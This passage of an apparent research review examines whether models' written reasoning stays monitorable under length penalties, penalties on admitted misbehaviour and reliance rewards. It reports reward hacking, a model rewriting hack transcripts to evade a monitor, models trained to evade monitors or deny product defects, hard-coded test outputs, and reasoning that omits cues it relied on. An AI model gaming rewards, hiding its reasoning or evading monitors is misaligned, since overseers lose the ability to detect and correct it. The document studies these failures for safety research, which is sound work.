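Penalising a model for admitting misbehaviour can make its written reasoning stop matching its behaviour when it can misbehave without writing about it and still be rewarded. OpenAI's experiment met both conditions. Anthropic tried to remove the reward for misbehaviour when it added training environments to discourage Mythos Preview from exceeding its permissions or making destructive deletions. These environments reward the model only for avoiding the behaviour, not for finishing the task, so misbehaving covertly earns no more than misbehaving openly. Some start after the misbehaviour has happened and train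 the model to admit it and avoid making things worse. They still score what the model writes or does next, but they encourage disclosure.

The amount of optimization pressure also matters. In a test of its training monitor, Anthropic had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of known reward hacks to make them harder to detect. After one attempt, detection rates fell by between 1% and 60%, but every hack was still detected often enough to count as a severe issue. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks dropped below that level. Reinforcement learning makes far more than 50 attempts, but Anthropic does not train against this monitor and therefore regards the longer test as unrealistically hard.

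Keeping the monitor out of the reward does not remove all the pressure on the written reasoning. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used their monitor to find and repair flaws in training environments, but they point out that this fixes only the flaws it flags. Cheating that the model doesn't mention would survive and could slowly spread, although they had found no evidence of this happening. Anthropic also acts on what its monitors find, but it develops each fix on separate data and holds back its outer layer of monitoring as a final test.

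Some goals of scoring the reasoning can be met in other ways. A company that wants users to see only polite, harmless reasoning can show them a summary written by another model and leave the original unscored. Capability gains from scoring are harder to get another way, and Baker and colleagues expect developers to have to accept somewhat weaker or more expensive models to keep the reasoning readable. They also suggest scoring only part of the reasoning. That might keep the benefits of step grading without losing the admissions, if scoring one part doesn't change what the model writes in the rest.

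## Length penalties

Every token of written reasoning costs money and keeps the user waiting, so developers often give shorter responses a higher reward. This length penalty lowers the reward as much for a sentence admitting to a shortcut as for an equally long sentence restating the question. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the 2025 paper behind OpenAI's monitorability evaluations, lists length penalties among the reasons to expect written reasoning to become less useful to monitors. Experiments have found this effect in some settings, but little change or even improvement in others.

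### Four ways to charge for length

In the formulas below, *n* is the number of tokens in a response, and *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

- ThinkPrune, from Hou and colleagues, sets a hard budget of *L* tokens. The reward is *c*, but the trainers cut the response off at *L* tokens before grading it.
- L1, from Aggarwal and Welleck, states a target length *b* in the prompt. The reward is *c* − α × |*b* − *n*|, so missing the target in either direction costs points.
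- The group length penalty, from the developers of the Chinese model Kimi k1.5, compares a response with the others sampled for the same question. Let λ = 0.5 − (*n* − *n*<sub>min</sub>) / (*n*<sub>max</sub> − *n*<sub>min</sub>), where *n*<sub>min</sub> and *n*<sub>max</sub> are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. A right answer earns 1 + β × λ. A wrong one earns β × λ if λ is negative and 0 otherwise.
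- Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, penalise only correct answers. The reward is *c* × (1 − α × σ(*z*)), where σ is the logistic function and *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the response is longer than the average correct response to that question.

Suppose a model gives three correct responses of 500, 800 and 1,500 tokens. Under the group penalty, the range is 1,000 tokens, so λ is 0.5 for the shortest, 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 for the middle one and 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 for the longest. With β = 0.4, they earn 1.20, 1.08 and 0.80. Had all three been wrong, they would have earned 0, 0 and −0.20, so a wrong answer never gains from being short. The other designs score the same correct responses differently (the settings are invented):

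| Reward | 500 tokens | 800 tokens | 1,500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard budget of 1,000 tokens | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Target of 1,000 tokens, α = 0.0003 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Group penalty, β = 0.4 | 1.20 | 1.08 | 0.80 |
| Penalty on correct answers only, α = 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

The designs differ most once the model has learned to be brief. If its responses shrink to 50, 80 and 150 tokens, the hard budget gives each a reward of 1 and no longer encourages shorter responses. The group penalty and the penalty on correct answers depend only on relative length, so they give exactly the same rewards as before and still encourage shorter responses. Under the target, a model that could answer at once would get a higher reward by writing close to 1,000 tokens first, even if the text did nothing to improve the answer.

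The training algorithm can also make a mild penalty severe if, like DeepSeek's, it divides each response's advantage by the group's standard deviation. Arora and Zanette consider a question that the model always gets right, with rewards spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The average is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12, so the shortest response has an advantage of:

(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3 ≈ 1.73

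Normalisation cancels out the penalty weight α, so a weight of 0.01 penalises length as strongly as one of 0.40. This happens on the questions the model finds easiest, where it is most likely to have a direct answer available. When Arora and Zanette tried this normalisation, response length fell rapidly and accuracy dropped sharply. They left it out of their main runs.

### How far the text can shrink

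Arora and Zanette prove that a model maximizing their reward gives the shortest correct response to every question. Correct responses earn at least 1 − α and wrong ones earn nothing, so the best model gives no wrong answers. Putting all the probability on the shortest correct response then raises the average reward further.

The proof assumes that training can give every possible response any probability. If one of those responses is the answer alone, the ideal model never reasons in writing, even on competition problems. Real models can't reach this optimum on hard problems because they can't find the answers without written reasoning. On easier questions, nothing in the reward stops them from answering directly, and the penalty on writing in the toy model has the same effect.

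In practice, the text did shrink most on easy problems. Arora and Zanette trained a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 for 100 steps. The table gives average tokens per response, with accuracy in brackets:

| Test | Before training | Trained without a penalty | Trained with α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1,547 (92.0%) | 1,271 (92.6%) | 133 (83.6%) |
| MATH-500 | 4,086 (93.2%) | 3,416 (92.7%) | 1,678 (84.4%) |
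| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 12,837 (56.3%) | 11,800 (54.1%) | 8,798 (49.9%) |

The penalised model wrote 91% less on GSM8K but only 31% less on AIME. Arora and Zanette attribute this difference to greater waste on easy problems, where the original model's response lengths varied more relative to their average, leaving more to cut. But accuracy fell even on easy problems, by more than eight points on GSM8K.

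The middle column shows that training can push a model towards shorter responses without a length penalty. The training code divided each response's loss by its length, which favours short correct responses over long ones. Without that division, responses became almost no shorter on average across the three tests. A study that compares a length penalty with "ordinary" answer grading may therefore be comparing two levels of pressure to shorten responses.

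When asked "What is 1+1?", the original model wrote more than a page, covering apples, binary numbers, Roman numerals and the Peano axioms. The penalised model wrote three sentences that identified the two numbers, added them and stated the sum. The model hardly needed either text to answer, so the penalty probably removed unnecessary text here without changing how the model reached the answer.

### Fifteen shortened models

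The October 2026 study by Lewis-Lim and colleagues at the University of Sheffield is the broadest test of how shortening written reasoning affects a reader. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on about 2,200 competition maths problems, using ThinkPrune, the group penalty or L1. They ran L1 with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which made five settings per model and 15 in all.

The first measure was normalized simulatability gain, which is how much the reasoning helps someone predict the model's other answers, as a share of the possible improvement. The tests covered seven sets of decisions, such as whether a patient has diabetes or an employee will leave.

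| Setting | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.9% | 32.7% | 38.4% |
| ThinkPrune | 29.6% | 29.0% | 38.5% |
| Group penalty | 33.1% | 23.0% | 29.7% |
| L1, target 512 | 30.6% | 24.6% | 21.5% |
| L1, target 1,000 | 26.4% | 24.3% | 21.3% |
| L1, target 3,000 | 25.3% | 26.4% | 20.3% |

The gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, but shorter text was not the main reason. Under the group penalty, Qwen3-8B wrote about 350 tokens per response, and its gain rose by 3 points. With the 3,000-token target, Olmo3-7B wrote nearly three times as much, yet its gain fell by 18 points.

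Most of the loss came from models answering less consistently, which lowers the maximum accuracy any predictor can reach. For Qwen3-4B under the group penalty, the highest gain any predictor could reach fell from 64.0% to 49.2%. Before training, real predictors had reached about 51% of that maximum. At that proportion, the 14.8-point fall in the maximum would have lowered their gain by about 7.6 points, roughly 80% of the actual loss. By this calculation, falling consistency explains more than half of the loss in eight of the 11 settings, but only 24% and 28% for Qwen3-4B with the two lower L1 targets. Across all 15 settings, changes in the gain correlated at 0.87 with changes in consistency and 0.46 with changes in length.

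The clearest example was diabetes prediction. Before training, Olmo3-7B diagnosed diabetes in every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and in only 1% of the rest. With the 1,000-token target, it predicted diabetes in 91% of samples for patients in the diabetic range, about half of samples for prediabetic patients and a quarter for patients with normal glucose. Its reasoning still described prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor. The gain on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. But on a bank marketing task, L1 made Qwen3-4B more consistent and raised the gain by around 20 points.

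Even if inconsistency is to blame, the written reasoning may still be part of the problem, because hastier reasoning could itself make answers vary if the answer depends on the text. The reasoning also became a worse guide in cases where a change to the patient or employee record changed the model's answer. Reading it already lowered predictors' accuracy on these cases by 2 to 3 points before training, and training lowered their accuracy by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

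L1 also seems to have damaged the models more generally. With the 512-token target, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from around 90% to 68% or 69% in all three models. Olmo3-7B barely followed its length targets, writing 1,231 tokens on MATH-500 with a target of 512 and 1,422 with a target of 3,000, and its accuracy stayed between about 67% and 71%. Models trained with ThinkPrune or the group penalty stayed at 90% or above. Some of the lost predictability under L1 may therefore reflect a weaker model, although Qwen3-4B lost almost 10 points of predictability under the group penalty without becoming less accurate on MATH-500.

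### Sycophancy stayed visible, medical cues less so

Lewis-Lim and colleagues next checked whether a monitor reading only the reasoning could tell that a cue had influenced the answer. They scored the monitor by g-mean squared, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. In the sycophancy test, the model helped a user with a question such as whether clean-energy tax credits are sound policy. The prompt or a tool's output revealed the user's leanings, either in a short profile or in raw material such as emails and browsing history.

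Detection fell by no more than 0.08 in any setting after training, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. The shortest texts still began by summarizing the user and linked the answer to that summary, as in "Since Greg is left leaning, he might emphasize the negative aspects". The trained models were also no more sycophantic than the original.

The medical test used 150 exam questions with an added sentence favouring a wrong option, such as a claim that most colleagues chose it. Scores fell by 0.1 or less in most settings. With the 512-token target, they fell by more than 0.2 for all three models, including a drop from 0.87 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B.

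The loss tended to be larger when a model's reasoning had shrunk more relative to its starting length, with a correlation of 0.68 across the settings. Absolute length did not predict the loss well, even though shorter text has less room to mention a cue. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote more than Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune, but it scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83.

Even relative compression probably explains only part of the loss in monitorability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the group penalty cut Olmo3-7B's reasoning from 3,162 tokens to 590, while L1 with the 512-token target cut it to 783. If the medical reasoning shrank in similar proportions, L1 lost more monitorability despite compressing the reasoning less. The lowest L1 target was also one of the settings that reduced accuracy most, so how the model learned to remove tokens may matter more than how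 many it removed.

Some of the shortened reasoning no longer mentioned the cue. In one case, a patient on two psychiatric drugs developed muscle rigidity and a high temperature after surgery, and the right treatment was dantrolene. The cue was a statement that doctors most often choose cyproheptadine. The original Qwen3-8B named the cue as its reason for choosing cyproheptadine. With the 512-token target, the model argued for the same drug on clinical grounds without mentioning the cue. The monitor judged that the 512-token version ignored the cue in 40% of the responses that gave the cued answer, up from 6%.

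Qwen3-4B more often kept the cue but presented it as support for a clinical conclusion, as in the osteosarcoma example quoted earlier. The share of such cases, which the monitor counts as failures to disclose, rose from 11% to 37%.

The cues also moved some models' answers more after training, a change that a monitor's detection rate alone would not reveal. For Qwen3-4B with the lowest target, the claim about colleagues raised the probability of the cued answer by 0.21 before training and by 0.31 after. For Olmo3-7B under the group penalty, the effect of a claim about what doctors usually diagnose rose from 0.25 to 0.39.

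It is unclear why sycophancy survives better. Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest that admitting to a user's influence may take only one sentence, but the same is true of admitting to a colleague's. Perhaps a model asked to help a particular user treats that user's views as part of the task, whereas a medical question calls for a clinical argument, and the model keeps only that argument when space runs out. The two monitors also had different instructions, so their scores are not strictly comparable.

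These losses are omission rather than concealment, because the training problems were ordinary maths and no response lost reward for naming a cue. If the training questions had contained cues, a length penalty would have created slight pressure against naming them. In the earlier example with a 1,000-token range, a 15-token admission lowers the reward by 0.4 × 15/1,000 = 0.006 under the group penalty, provided it doesn't change which responses are shortest and longest. By comparison, OpenAI's penalty for admitting to cheating took away the whole reward.

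### Mentioning a hint or admitting to using it

Arora and Zanette found that a stronger penalty in their reward made models disclose hints less often, but a 2026 replication found that it made them disclose hints more often. The May 2025 version of Arora and Zanette's paper doesn't include their hint test. According to the replication, when a model switched to an answer that a Stanford professor supposedly favoured, the two researchers searched its reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor".

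The replication used a judge model with a stricter criterion. Reasoning counted as disclosure only if it treated the hint as a reason for the answer. A remark that the professor thinks the answer is A, followed by a promise to reason independently, did not count. Such a remark contains the keywords but misleads the reader if the hint changed the answer.

When the replicators applied this criterion to Arora and Zanette's own trained models, disclosure rose with the strength of the penalty for every type of hint. When they went back to counting mentions, they reproduced the original results to within the margin of error for all but one model. The two trends are therefore compatible. Invented figures for 100 answers that switched to the hint show how:

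| What the reasoning does with the hint | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gives it as a reason for the answer | 20 | 30 |
| Mentions it but claims independence | 40 | 10 |
| Leaves it out | 40 | 60 |

In this example, mentions of the hint fall from 60 to 40 while admissions of reliance rise from 20 to 30. A rise in admissions, the stricter measure, therefore does not mean that fewer influences go unreported. The stricter count is better for judging whether the model relied on the professor, but a reader who would investigate any mention now has fewer to investigate.

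How often models mentioned the same hint also varied considerably depending on whether it came at the start, middle or end of the prompt, and the replicators had to try several positions before they matched the original figures. They put it in the middle for their main tests because that position is more common in other studies and changed the most answers. The rate of disclosure in any one study therefore depends partly on its prompt layout.

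Mentions may have fallen because models often bring up a hint while reconsidering. The essay *Unfaithful Chain of Thought as Nudged Reasoning* gives the example of a model that writes "Wait, the professor suggested" partway through its reasoning. According to the replication, Arora and Zanette's penalty cut such backtracking from 19.14 times per MATH-500 answer to 6.39. Less backtracking would give a model fewer occasions to mention the hint, although nobody has tested this directly.

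Shorter responses explain only part of the rise in disclosure. Anthropic had found that reasoning that left out a hint was, on average, substantially longer than reasoning that disclosed it, so a length penalty might raise disclosure just by making the model produce more of the short responses it already sometimes gave. To test this, the replicators took Qwen3-4B's disclosure rate at each length before training and calculated what its overall rate would have been if its responses had been as short as the trained model's. The difference in length left about 59% of the increase unexplained, and penalised models disclosed more even among responses of equal length.

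The replicators also asked models whether the hint had been a significant input, then asked the negated question to offset any bias toward answering yes or no. When the original reasoning had mentioned the hint, the penalised model was more likely to report using it. This held even when both models were given the untrained model's reasoning to read, so the training had changed how the model answered the question as well as the reasoning it was asked about.

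The replication covered Qwen3-4B, an 8-billion-parameter Nvidia model and the distilled DeepSeek models. Disclosure rose roughly in line with compression, up to the largest length reductions reached, about 85%. That conflicts with the medical results from Sheffield. The criterion can't explain the conflict, because the Sheffield monitor also required evidence of influence, but the type of penalty might. The replication penalized length only in correct answers and found no loss of accuracy on competition maths, whereas the largest drops in disclosure at Sheffield came from L1 models that had become much less accurate. The cues and scoring formulas also differ, and no study has run both tests on the same models.

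Other studies also report mixed results. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, *Reasoning under Pressure* (MacDermott, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitorability. The models learned to get around the penalty by reasoning in Chinese, presumably because Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a simple word counter would count very few. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this on toy tasks, using a penalty that applied only above a fixed length.

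### Cutting steps the answer needs

A penalty can also change how a model does a task. The replicators gave Qwen3-4B a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelling, "independant", and asked it to count the spelling errors. Before training, the model copied out each word to check it and was right 94% of the time. After 100 steps with α = 0.4, it was right 84% of the time. In half of the wrong cases, it considered the text a paragraph at a time and reported no errors.

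This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing a shift toward direct answering. When the model checked a whole paragraph without writing out its words, it had to find the error internally, which it did less well. It chose this approach at the start of its reasoning, so the penalty had affected its plan and not just its wording. Telling it to go step by step brought back the original method. The evidence is modest, with about 100 runs per model and a difference of roughly 2.3 standard errors. The comparison was with the model before any reinforcement learning, so some of the change might have come from the maths training instead of the penalty.

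In a coding test, the model had to move one function out of a class and return the complete program. On two of the tasks, the most heavily penalised model made the required change but often stopped before copying out the rest of the class. Performance recovered fully when the replicators reordered the code so that a later function also needed editing. A judge reading the reasoning could not detect the decision to leave code out, so the reasoning omitted a shortcut that was visible in the output.

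### What remains unknown about the direct route

Apart from such clues, the studies of length penalties measured omission and predictability but not bypass, because none of them altered the shortened reasoning to see whether the answer changed. In Arora and Zanette's GSM8K results, a model got most answers right after 133 tokens instead of 1,547, so most of the original text was unnecessary for those answers. The remaining 133 tokens might contain the steps that produce the answer, or the model might not need them either.

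The missing medical cues don't settle it either, because a cue can affect the reasoning without being mentioned in it. Zaman and Srivastava give an example in which a hint led a model to reinterpret an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear of obstructions, and in others the hint introduced factual errors into the steps. The cue could likewise have shaped the clinical argument for cyproheptadine, which then produced the answer, or the model could have settled on the drug when it read the cue. Swapping the reasoning written with and without the cue, before and after training, would distinguish these possibilities.

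A length penalty can raise truncation-based measures such as CIR even when the model relies on its reasoning exactly as much as before. The earlier ten-step chain had a CIR of only about 0.05 because eight of its steps were checks. If a length penalty removes those checks and changes nothing else, CIR rises to 0.531/2, or about 0.27. Replacing the whole text with filler of the same length and comparing accuracy avoids this problem, because the result doesn't depend on how many cutting points follow the answer.

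## Rewards that pay for relying on the reasoning

When only the answer was graded, models ended up making little use of their written reasoning on many of the 40 puzzle types. Several groups have therefore tried rewarding models for answers that depend on the reasoning. A higher score on the rewarded measure is weak evidence that this worked. The evidence is stronger if a separate test, such as changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes, also shows more reliance.

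### Adding CIR or SR to the reward

Yu and colleagues kept the checker's score for the answer and added one of their two measures, multiplied by a weight:

- reward = answer score + α × SR
- reward = answer score + β × CIR

To limit the cost, they sampled four responses per question instead of eight when rewarding SR, and cut the reasoning at only ten points when rewarding CIR. Weights of 1 gave the best results. Rewarding either measure generally raised the other too, and accuracy ended about where it did under answer-only grading. Three more runs with a CIR weight of 0.8 also ended at similar accuracy, although answer-only grading improved accuracy faster at first. They did not repeat the SR runs because calling the verifier was too expensive.

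A model could also earn an SR reward by copying the question into its reasoning. Yu and colleagues therefore rescored the trained models' reasoning with the stricter version of SR, which removes such copies. The stricter score also rose, so copying doesn't explain the whole gain.

The CIR reward has a different weakness, which is that it favors a late jump in the probability of the answer. In the earlier ten-step chain, the jump came at step two and CIR was about 0.05. If it had come at step ten, CIR would have been 9 × 0.531 / 10, or 0.48. With a weight of 1, the late jump adds 0.43 to the reward, almost half of what a right answer adds. A model could get this extra reward by dropping its checks or by delaying an answer it already had. A rise in CIR is therefore more informative when training rewarded SR instead, because a late jump then brought no extra reward. Even then, a complete worked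 solution naturally puts its answer at the end, which could also raise CIR. A comparison with filler text would help separate these explanations.

### Teaching useful steps first

For eight of the puzzle types with CIR and SR near zero, Yu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini write solutions as if teaching a student. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 2, 8, 64 or 512 of these solutions, with the final answers removed, and then trained it with ordinary answer-only grading.

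| Expert texts | CIR after reinforcement learning | SR after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18 to 0.28 | about 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

On the matrix task, after 64 expert texts and reinforcement learning, the model wrote out the intermediate grids that it had previously skipped.

This is better evidence of reliance than the CIR reward provides. Both measures kept rising during reinforcement learning even though the reward included neither, and accuracy ended well above what the model reached without expert texts. The simplest explanation is that writing out its reasoning now let the model solve some puzzles that it couldn't solve by answering directly. Unlike the added rewards, the method needs a source of good solutions.

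### Reasoning that other models can follow

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rewards reasoning that leads other models to the same answer. In its method, REMUL, a "speaker" model answers a question with written reasoning. The trainers cut that reasoning off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines and give each shortened version, along with the question, to three "listener" models. Each listener continues the reasoning and gives its own answer. The speaker earns a point each time a listener's answer matches its own, whether or not that answer is correct, for a maximum of nine.

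Training on matches alone lowered accuracy. Adding a reward for correctness also worked poorly, and Sivakumaran and colleagues conclude that the two rewards conflict. The point values may have contributed, because their formula gave three points for a right answer and up to nine for matching. REMUL instead uses reinforcement learning for matches, then fine-tunes a small set of added weights on correct answers, with no training signal on the reasoning tokens.

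The table shows results for Qwen3-14B, averaged over four reasoning benchmarks. The hint column shows how often the model cited a user's suggested answer when that suggestion had changed the model's answer. The truncation score is higher when the model needs more of its reasoning to reach the answer, and the mistake score is higher when errors planted in the reasoning change the answer more often.

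| Training | Accuracy | Cites the hint | Truncation score | Mistake score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Correctness only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Matches only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Matches and correctness in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Citing the hint | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.39 | 0.67 |

In the last row, rewarding the model for citing the hint raised its citation rate by more than 12 points, but both measures of reliance fell. Training can therefore make a model disclose more in its reasoning while its answer depends less on that reasoning. REMUL improved all three measures without rewarding any of them directly.

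The simplest way to game the match reward would be to state the answer in the first quarter of the text, so that every listener could copy it. This strategy should have lowered the truncation score, but the score rose on average, though not on the MuSR benchmark's murder mysteries. A speaker could also favour answers that listeners would give from the question alone, which might explain why training on matches lowered accuracy.

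The gains in reliance are modest, and neither test compares the altered reasoning with neutral filler. A higher mistake score can also mean the model has become worse at catching errors. Replacing the three listeners with one chosen at random removed most or all of the improvement on the two benchmarks where the researchers tried it.

### Changing the update instead of the reward

Jia and colleagues left the reward alone and changed how training uses it to adjust the weights. They tried four methods:

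- The update mask hides the question from the answer tokens while the training code computes the update.
- The gradient mask, described earlier, only stops the update from directly strengthening the answer's attention to the question.
- CoT gradient lets only the positions in the written reasoning contribute to changes in the weights.
- FACT disturbs the model's internal representation of the question during the update, in the direction that does most damage, so that the model learns to depend on it less.

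They first used the arithmetic problems with a professor's guess. All four methods made a one-billion-parameter Gemma model mention the guess more often than standard training did. To check whether the guess now acted through the text, the researchers changed its value either in the question or in the reasoning and measured how far each change shifted the probabilities of the answers. They combined the two shifts into one score:

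(shift from the reasoning − shift from the question) / (shift from the reasoning + shift from the question)

For instance, shifts of 0.3 from the reasoning and 0.1 from the question give a score of 0.5. Under standard training the score became increasingly negative, so the question had more influence than the reasoning. With CoT gradient and the two masks, the score stayed near or above zero. FACT helped less consistently.

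This is the most direct evidence from these methods that training moved an influence from the direct route to the reasoning route. However, a score near zero means that the question still has about as much influence as the text. The test also depends partly on whether the reasoning mentions the guess, because if it doesn't, there is no value to change.

The other experiments mainly show better disclosure. Jia and colleagues rewarded Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion parameters for repairing code so that it passed a visible set of tests. Under every method, the models learned to hard-code the expected outputs in a lookup table. The 4B models passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of hidden ones. After standard training, the reasoning almost never contained the lookup table. CoT gradient, the update mask and FACT made it appear there much more often, so a reader could see the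 cheating. The gradient mask did not have this effect.

The improvement also carried over to hints that were not used in training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary maths problems and then tested it with wrong hints. CoT gradient matched standard training on accuracy, and the two models followed wrong hints about equally often. The model trained with CoT gradient continued to mention the hints it followed, while the other mentioned them less as training went on. The two masks required too many computing resources to run at this scale because they don't work with the efficient attention code that trainers normally use.

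### A consistency reward and a reliance bonus that failed

A reward for agreement between reasoning and answer can fail if the training questions offer an easier way to earn it. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, researchers at Apple trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer questions about images. They had seen consistency decline under ordinary rewards, so they gave credit only when the answer was right and the reasoning supported it, which helped keep the two in agreement.

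This reward caused problems when combined with training examples meant to make the model resist misleading text. In those examples, 40% of the questions came with an addition, which was equally likely to be a right caption, a wrong caption, a right opening for the reasoning or a wrong one. Following a right caption or opening was an easy way to produce a correct answer with matching reasoning. After a wrong opening, a right answer earned no reward unless the model first corrected the reasoning in its text. Training collapsed into following the helpful additions, and the model didn't learn to tell right additions from wrong ones.

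Even without the collapse, the reward would have been more likely to improve the written reasoning than to make the model rely on it, because a model that picks its answer from the image and then writes reasoning to match still receives full credit.

Mendi and Bent did reward a measure of reliance in their study of group conversations. A correct decision earned 1, or 1.3 if cutting the reasoning short would have changed it. They then measured reliance with their filler comparison:

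| Training | Filler-adjusted effect of the reasoning, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | +12.6 |
| Accuracy reward, three runs | +4.6, −7.0, +11.0 |
| Accuracy reward with the reliance bonus, three runs | +8.0, +11.0, +6.3 |

The three runs with the bonus average 8.4 points, and the three without it average 2.9. Scores vary so much between runs that six runs are too few to show that the bonus caused the gap. Neither average exceeds the untrained model's score, and the quality of the decisions hardly changed.

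The model could also easily earn the bonus without relying on the content of its reasoning. When it correctly decided to stay silent, it could receive the bonus just because the cut disturbed the format and pushed it back toward speaking. Mendi and Bent suggest basing future rewards on a comparison with neutral filler.

The training signal may also have been too weak. In the original set-up, all eight responses received the same score in about 15 of every 16 groups, and such groups produce no update. More varied sampling and longer training fixed most of this but did not improve decisions. The researchers did not report how these changes affected reliance on the reasoning.

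### Teaching models to describe what influenced them

Two papers from October 2026 treat monitorability as something to train in a separate stage, after a model has learned its other skills. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, built pairs of tasks that differ by one addition to the prompt. The addition might be a relevant fact, a suggested answer, pressure to answer wrongly on purpose, or an incentive to deceive. They used the pairs to train models in three ways:

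- In supervised fine-tuning, a frozen copy of the model receives private guidance to explain how it used or rejected the addition. The model then learns to produce the copy's responses without the guidance.
- In reinforcement learning, judge models score the reasoning and the answer separately.
- In on-policy self-distillation, the model writes its own responses and learns from a guided teacher's feedback on them.

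The study also shows that the adjusted rate, the usual measure of success, can overstate detection. In the earlier g-mean squared example, 70 of every 100 responses with the hint give C, at least 60 of them because of the hint, and the monitor flags 42. If the hint caused exactly 60 and all 42 flagged answers are among them, the monitor catches 70% of the answers that the hint caused, which is the adjusted rate. If the flagged answers include the ten that the hint did not cause, the monitor catches only 32 of the 60, or 53%.

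Fu, Li and colleagues therefore report scores based on both bounds. On 12 tasks from the public benchmark MonitorBench, all three training methods generally raised both scores across several models and monitors. The team had removed training data that overlapped with the benchmark, so the gains suggest some transfer to new tasks. Results on single tasks can still be ambiguous. For Qwen3.5-4B on logic problems with suggested answers, self-distillation raised the upper score by 12.45 points but lowered the lower one by 6.22.

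All three methods teach a model to mention an influence that it might otherwise leave out of its written reasoning. They don't reward answers that depend on that reasoning, and the study tests whether a monitor can find evidence of the influence, not whether the model used its reasoning. These need separate tests because a model can improve on one while getting worse on the other, as REMUL's comparison model did when it became better at citing hints but relied less on its written reasoning.

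### Rewarding text that predicts the output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, use no monitor in training. They reward the mutual information between reasoning and output, meaning how much the reasoning tells an observer about the output beyond what the question already does. For each question, the model writes several pieces of reasoning, each followed by an output. The reward for one response compares the probability of its output after its own reasoning with the average probability of that output after all the sampled reasoning:

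reward = (1 / output length) × log [*p*(output | question, own reasoning) / average *p*(output | question, each sampled reasoning)]

Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of three alternatives. The average of the four is 0.35, and the reward is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the model answers entirely directly, swapping the reasoning doesn't change the probability, so the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero.

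The reward is also zero when every piece of reasoning reliably leads to the same answer. A model that always multiplies two long numbers correctly in its written reasoning gets no reward, even if it could never have found the product by answering directly. Because the method depends on differences between responses, it can miss reliance on the reasoning when the model is consistent.

Training concentrates on the least informative three quarters of the responses. It also limits how far the model can change the output that follows a given piece of reasoning, which makes it harder for the model to invent a private code. The information reward acts only on the reasoning tokens, so the model mainly learns to write different reasoning rather than to use the same reasoning more.

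Anwar and colleagues first applied this to three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor:

| Model and cause of the damage | Before the new training | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, after a length penalty | A judge's rating on science questions had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 | Recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the savings in length |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after training to evade a monitor on coding tasks | Cheated in 86.3% of responses, and a monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating | Cheated in 26.6%, and the monitor caught 37.4% |
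| GPT-OSS-120B, after fine-tuning on documents about hiding product defects and being monitored | Denied a defect in 55.6% of relevant responses, and a monitor caught 39.5% of the denials | Denied it in 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1% |

Some of the gains carried over to new tasks. After training only on science questions, the shortened model recovered 42% of its loss on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro and 24% of its loss on the AIME maths problems. The AIME recovery was less than 0.06 points on the judge's four-point scale.

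The evidence for new monitors is stronger because the training used no monitors. A distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was trained in the same way on each of three safety benchmarks separately. Two monitor models then predicted from part of its reasoning whether it would respond safely. Their balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe responses equal weight, rose by 3 to 11 points. These tests used new questions from the benchmark the model had trained on, so they provide little evidence about transfer to other kinds of task.

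Two experiments examined whether the reasoning affected the output. In the coding task, Anwar and colleagues had the models from before and after training write code from each other's reasoning. The old model already wrote correct code when given the new kind of reasoning, so most of the improvement came from the reasoning. The reasoning therefore did influence the code, but the model had largely replaced plans that led to cheating with plans that led to honest solutions, rather than simply starting to disclose what it was already doing.

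The second experiment counted how often at least one passage of the reasoning shifted the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. On science questions, with the looser of two limits on changes to the output, the share of such responses rose from 37.4% to 41.9% in the shortened GPT-OSS-120B and from 41.9% to 45.5% in the original, but the 95% intervals overlap widely in both cases. On ethical judgements with a biasing cue, the share for GPT-OSS-20B rose from 24% to 32%. However, its reasoning more than doubled in length, which gave more chances for at least one passage to matter, and influential passages became a smaller part of it. The evidence that this training makes reasoning more informative to a monitor is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it moves computation into the text.

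## The model's ability to answer without writing

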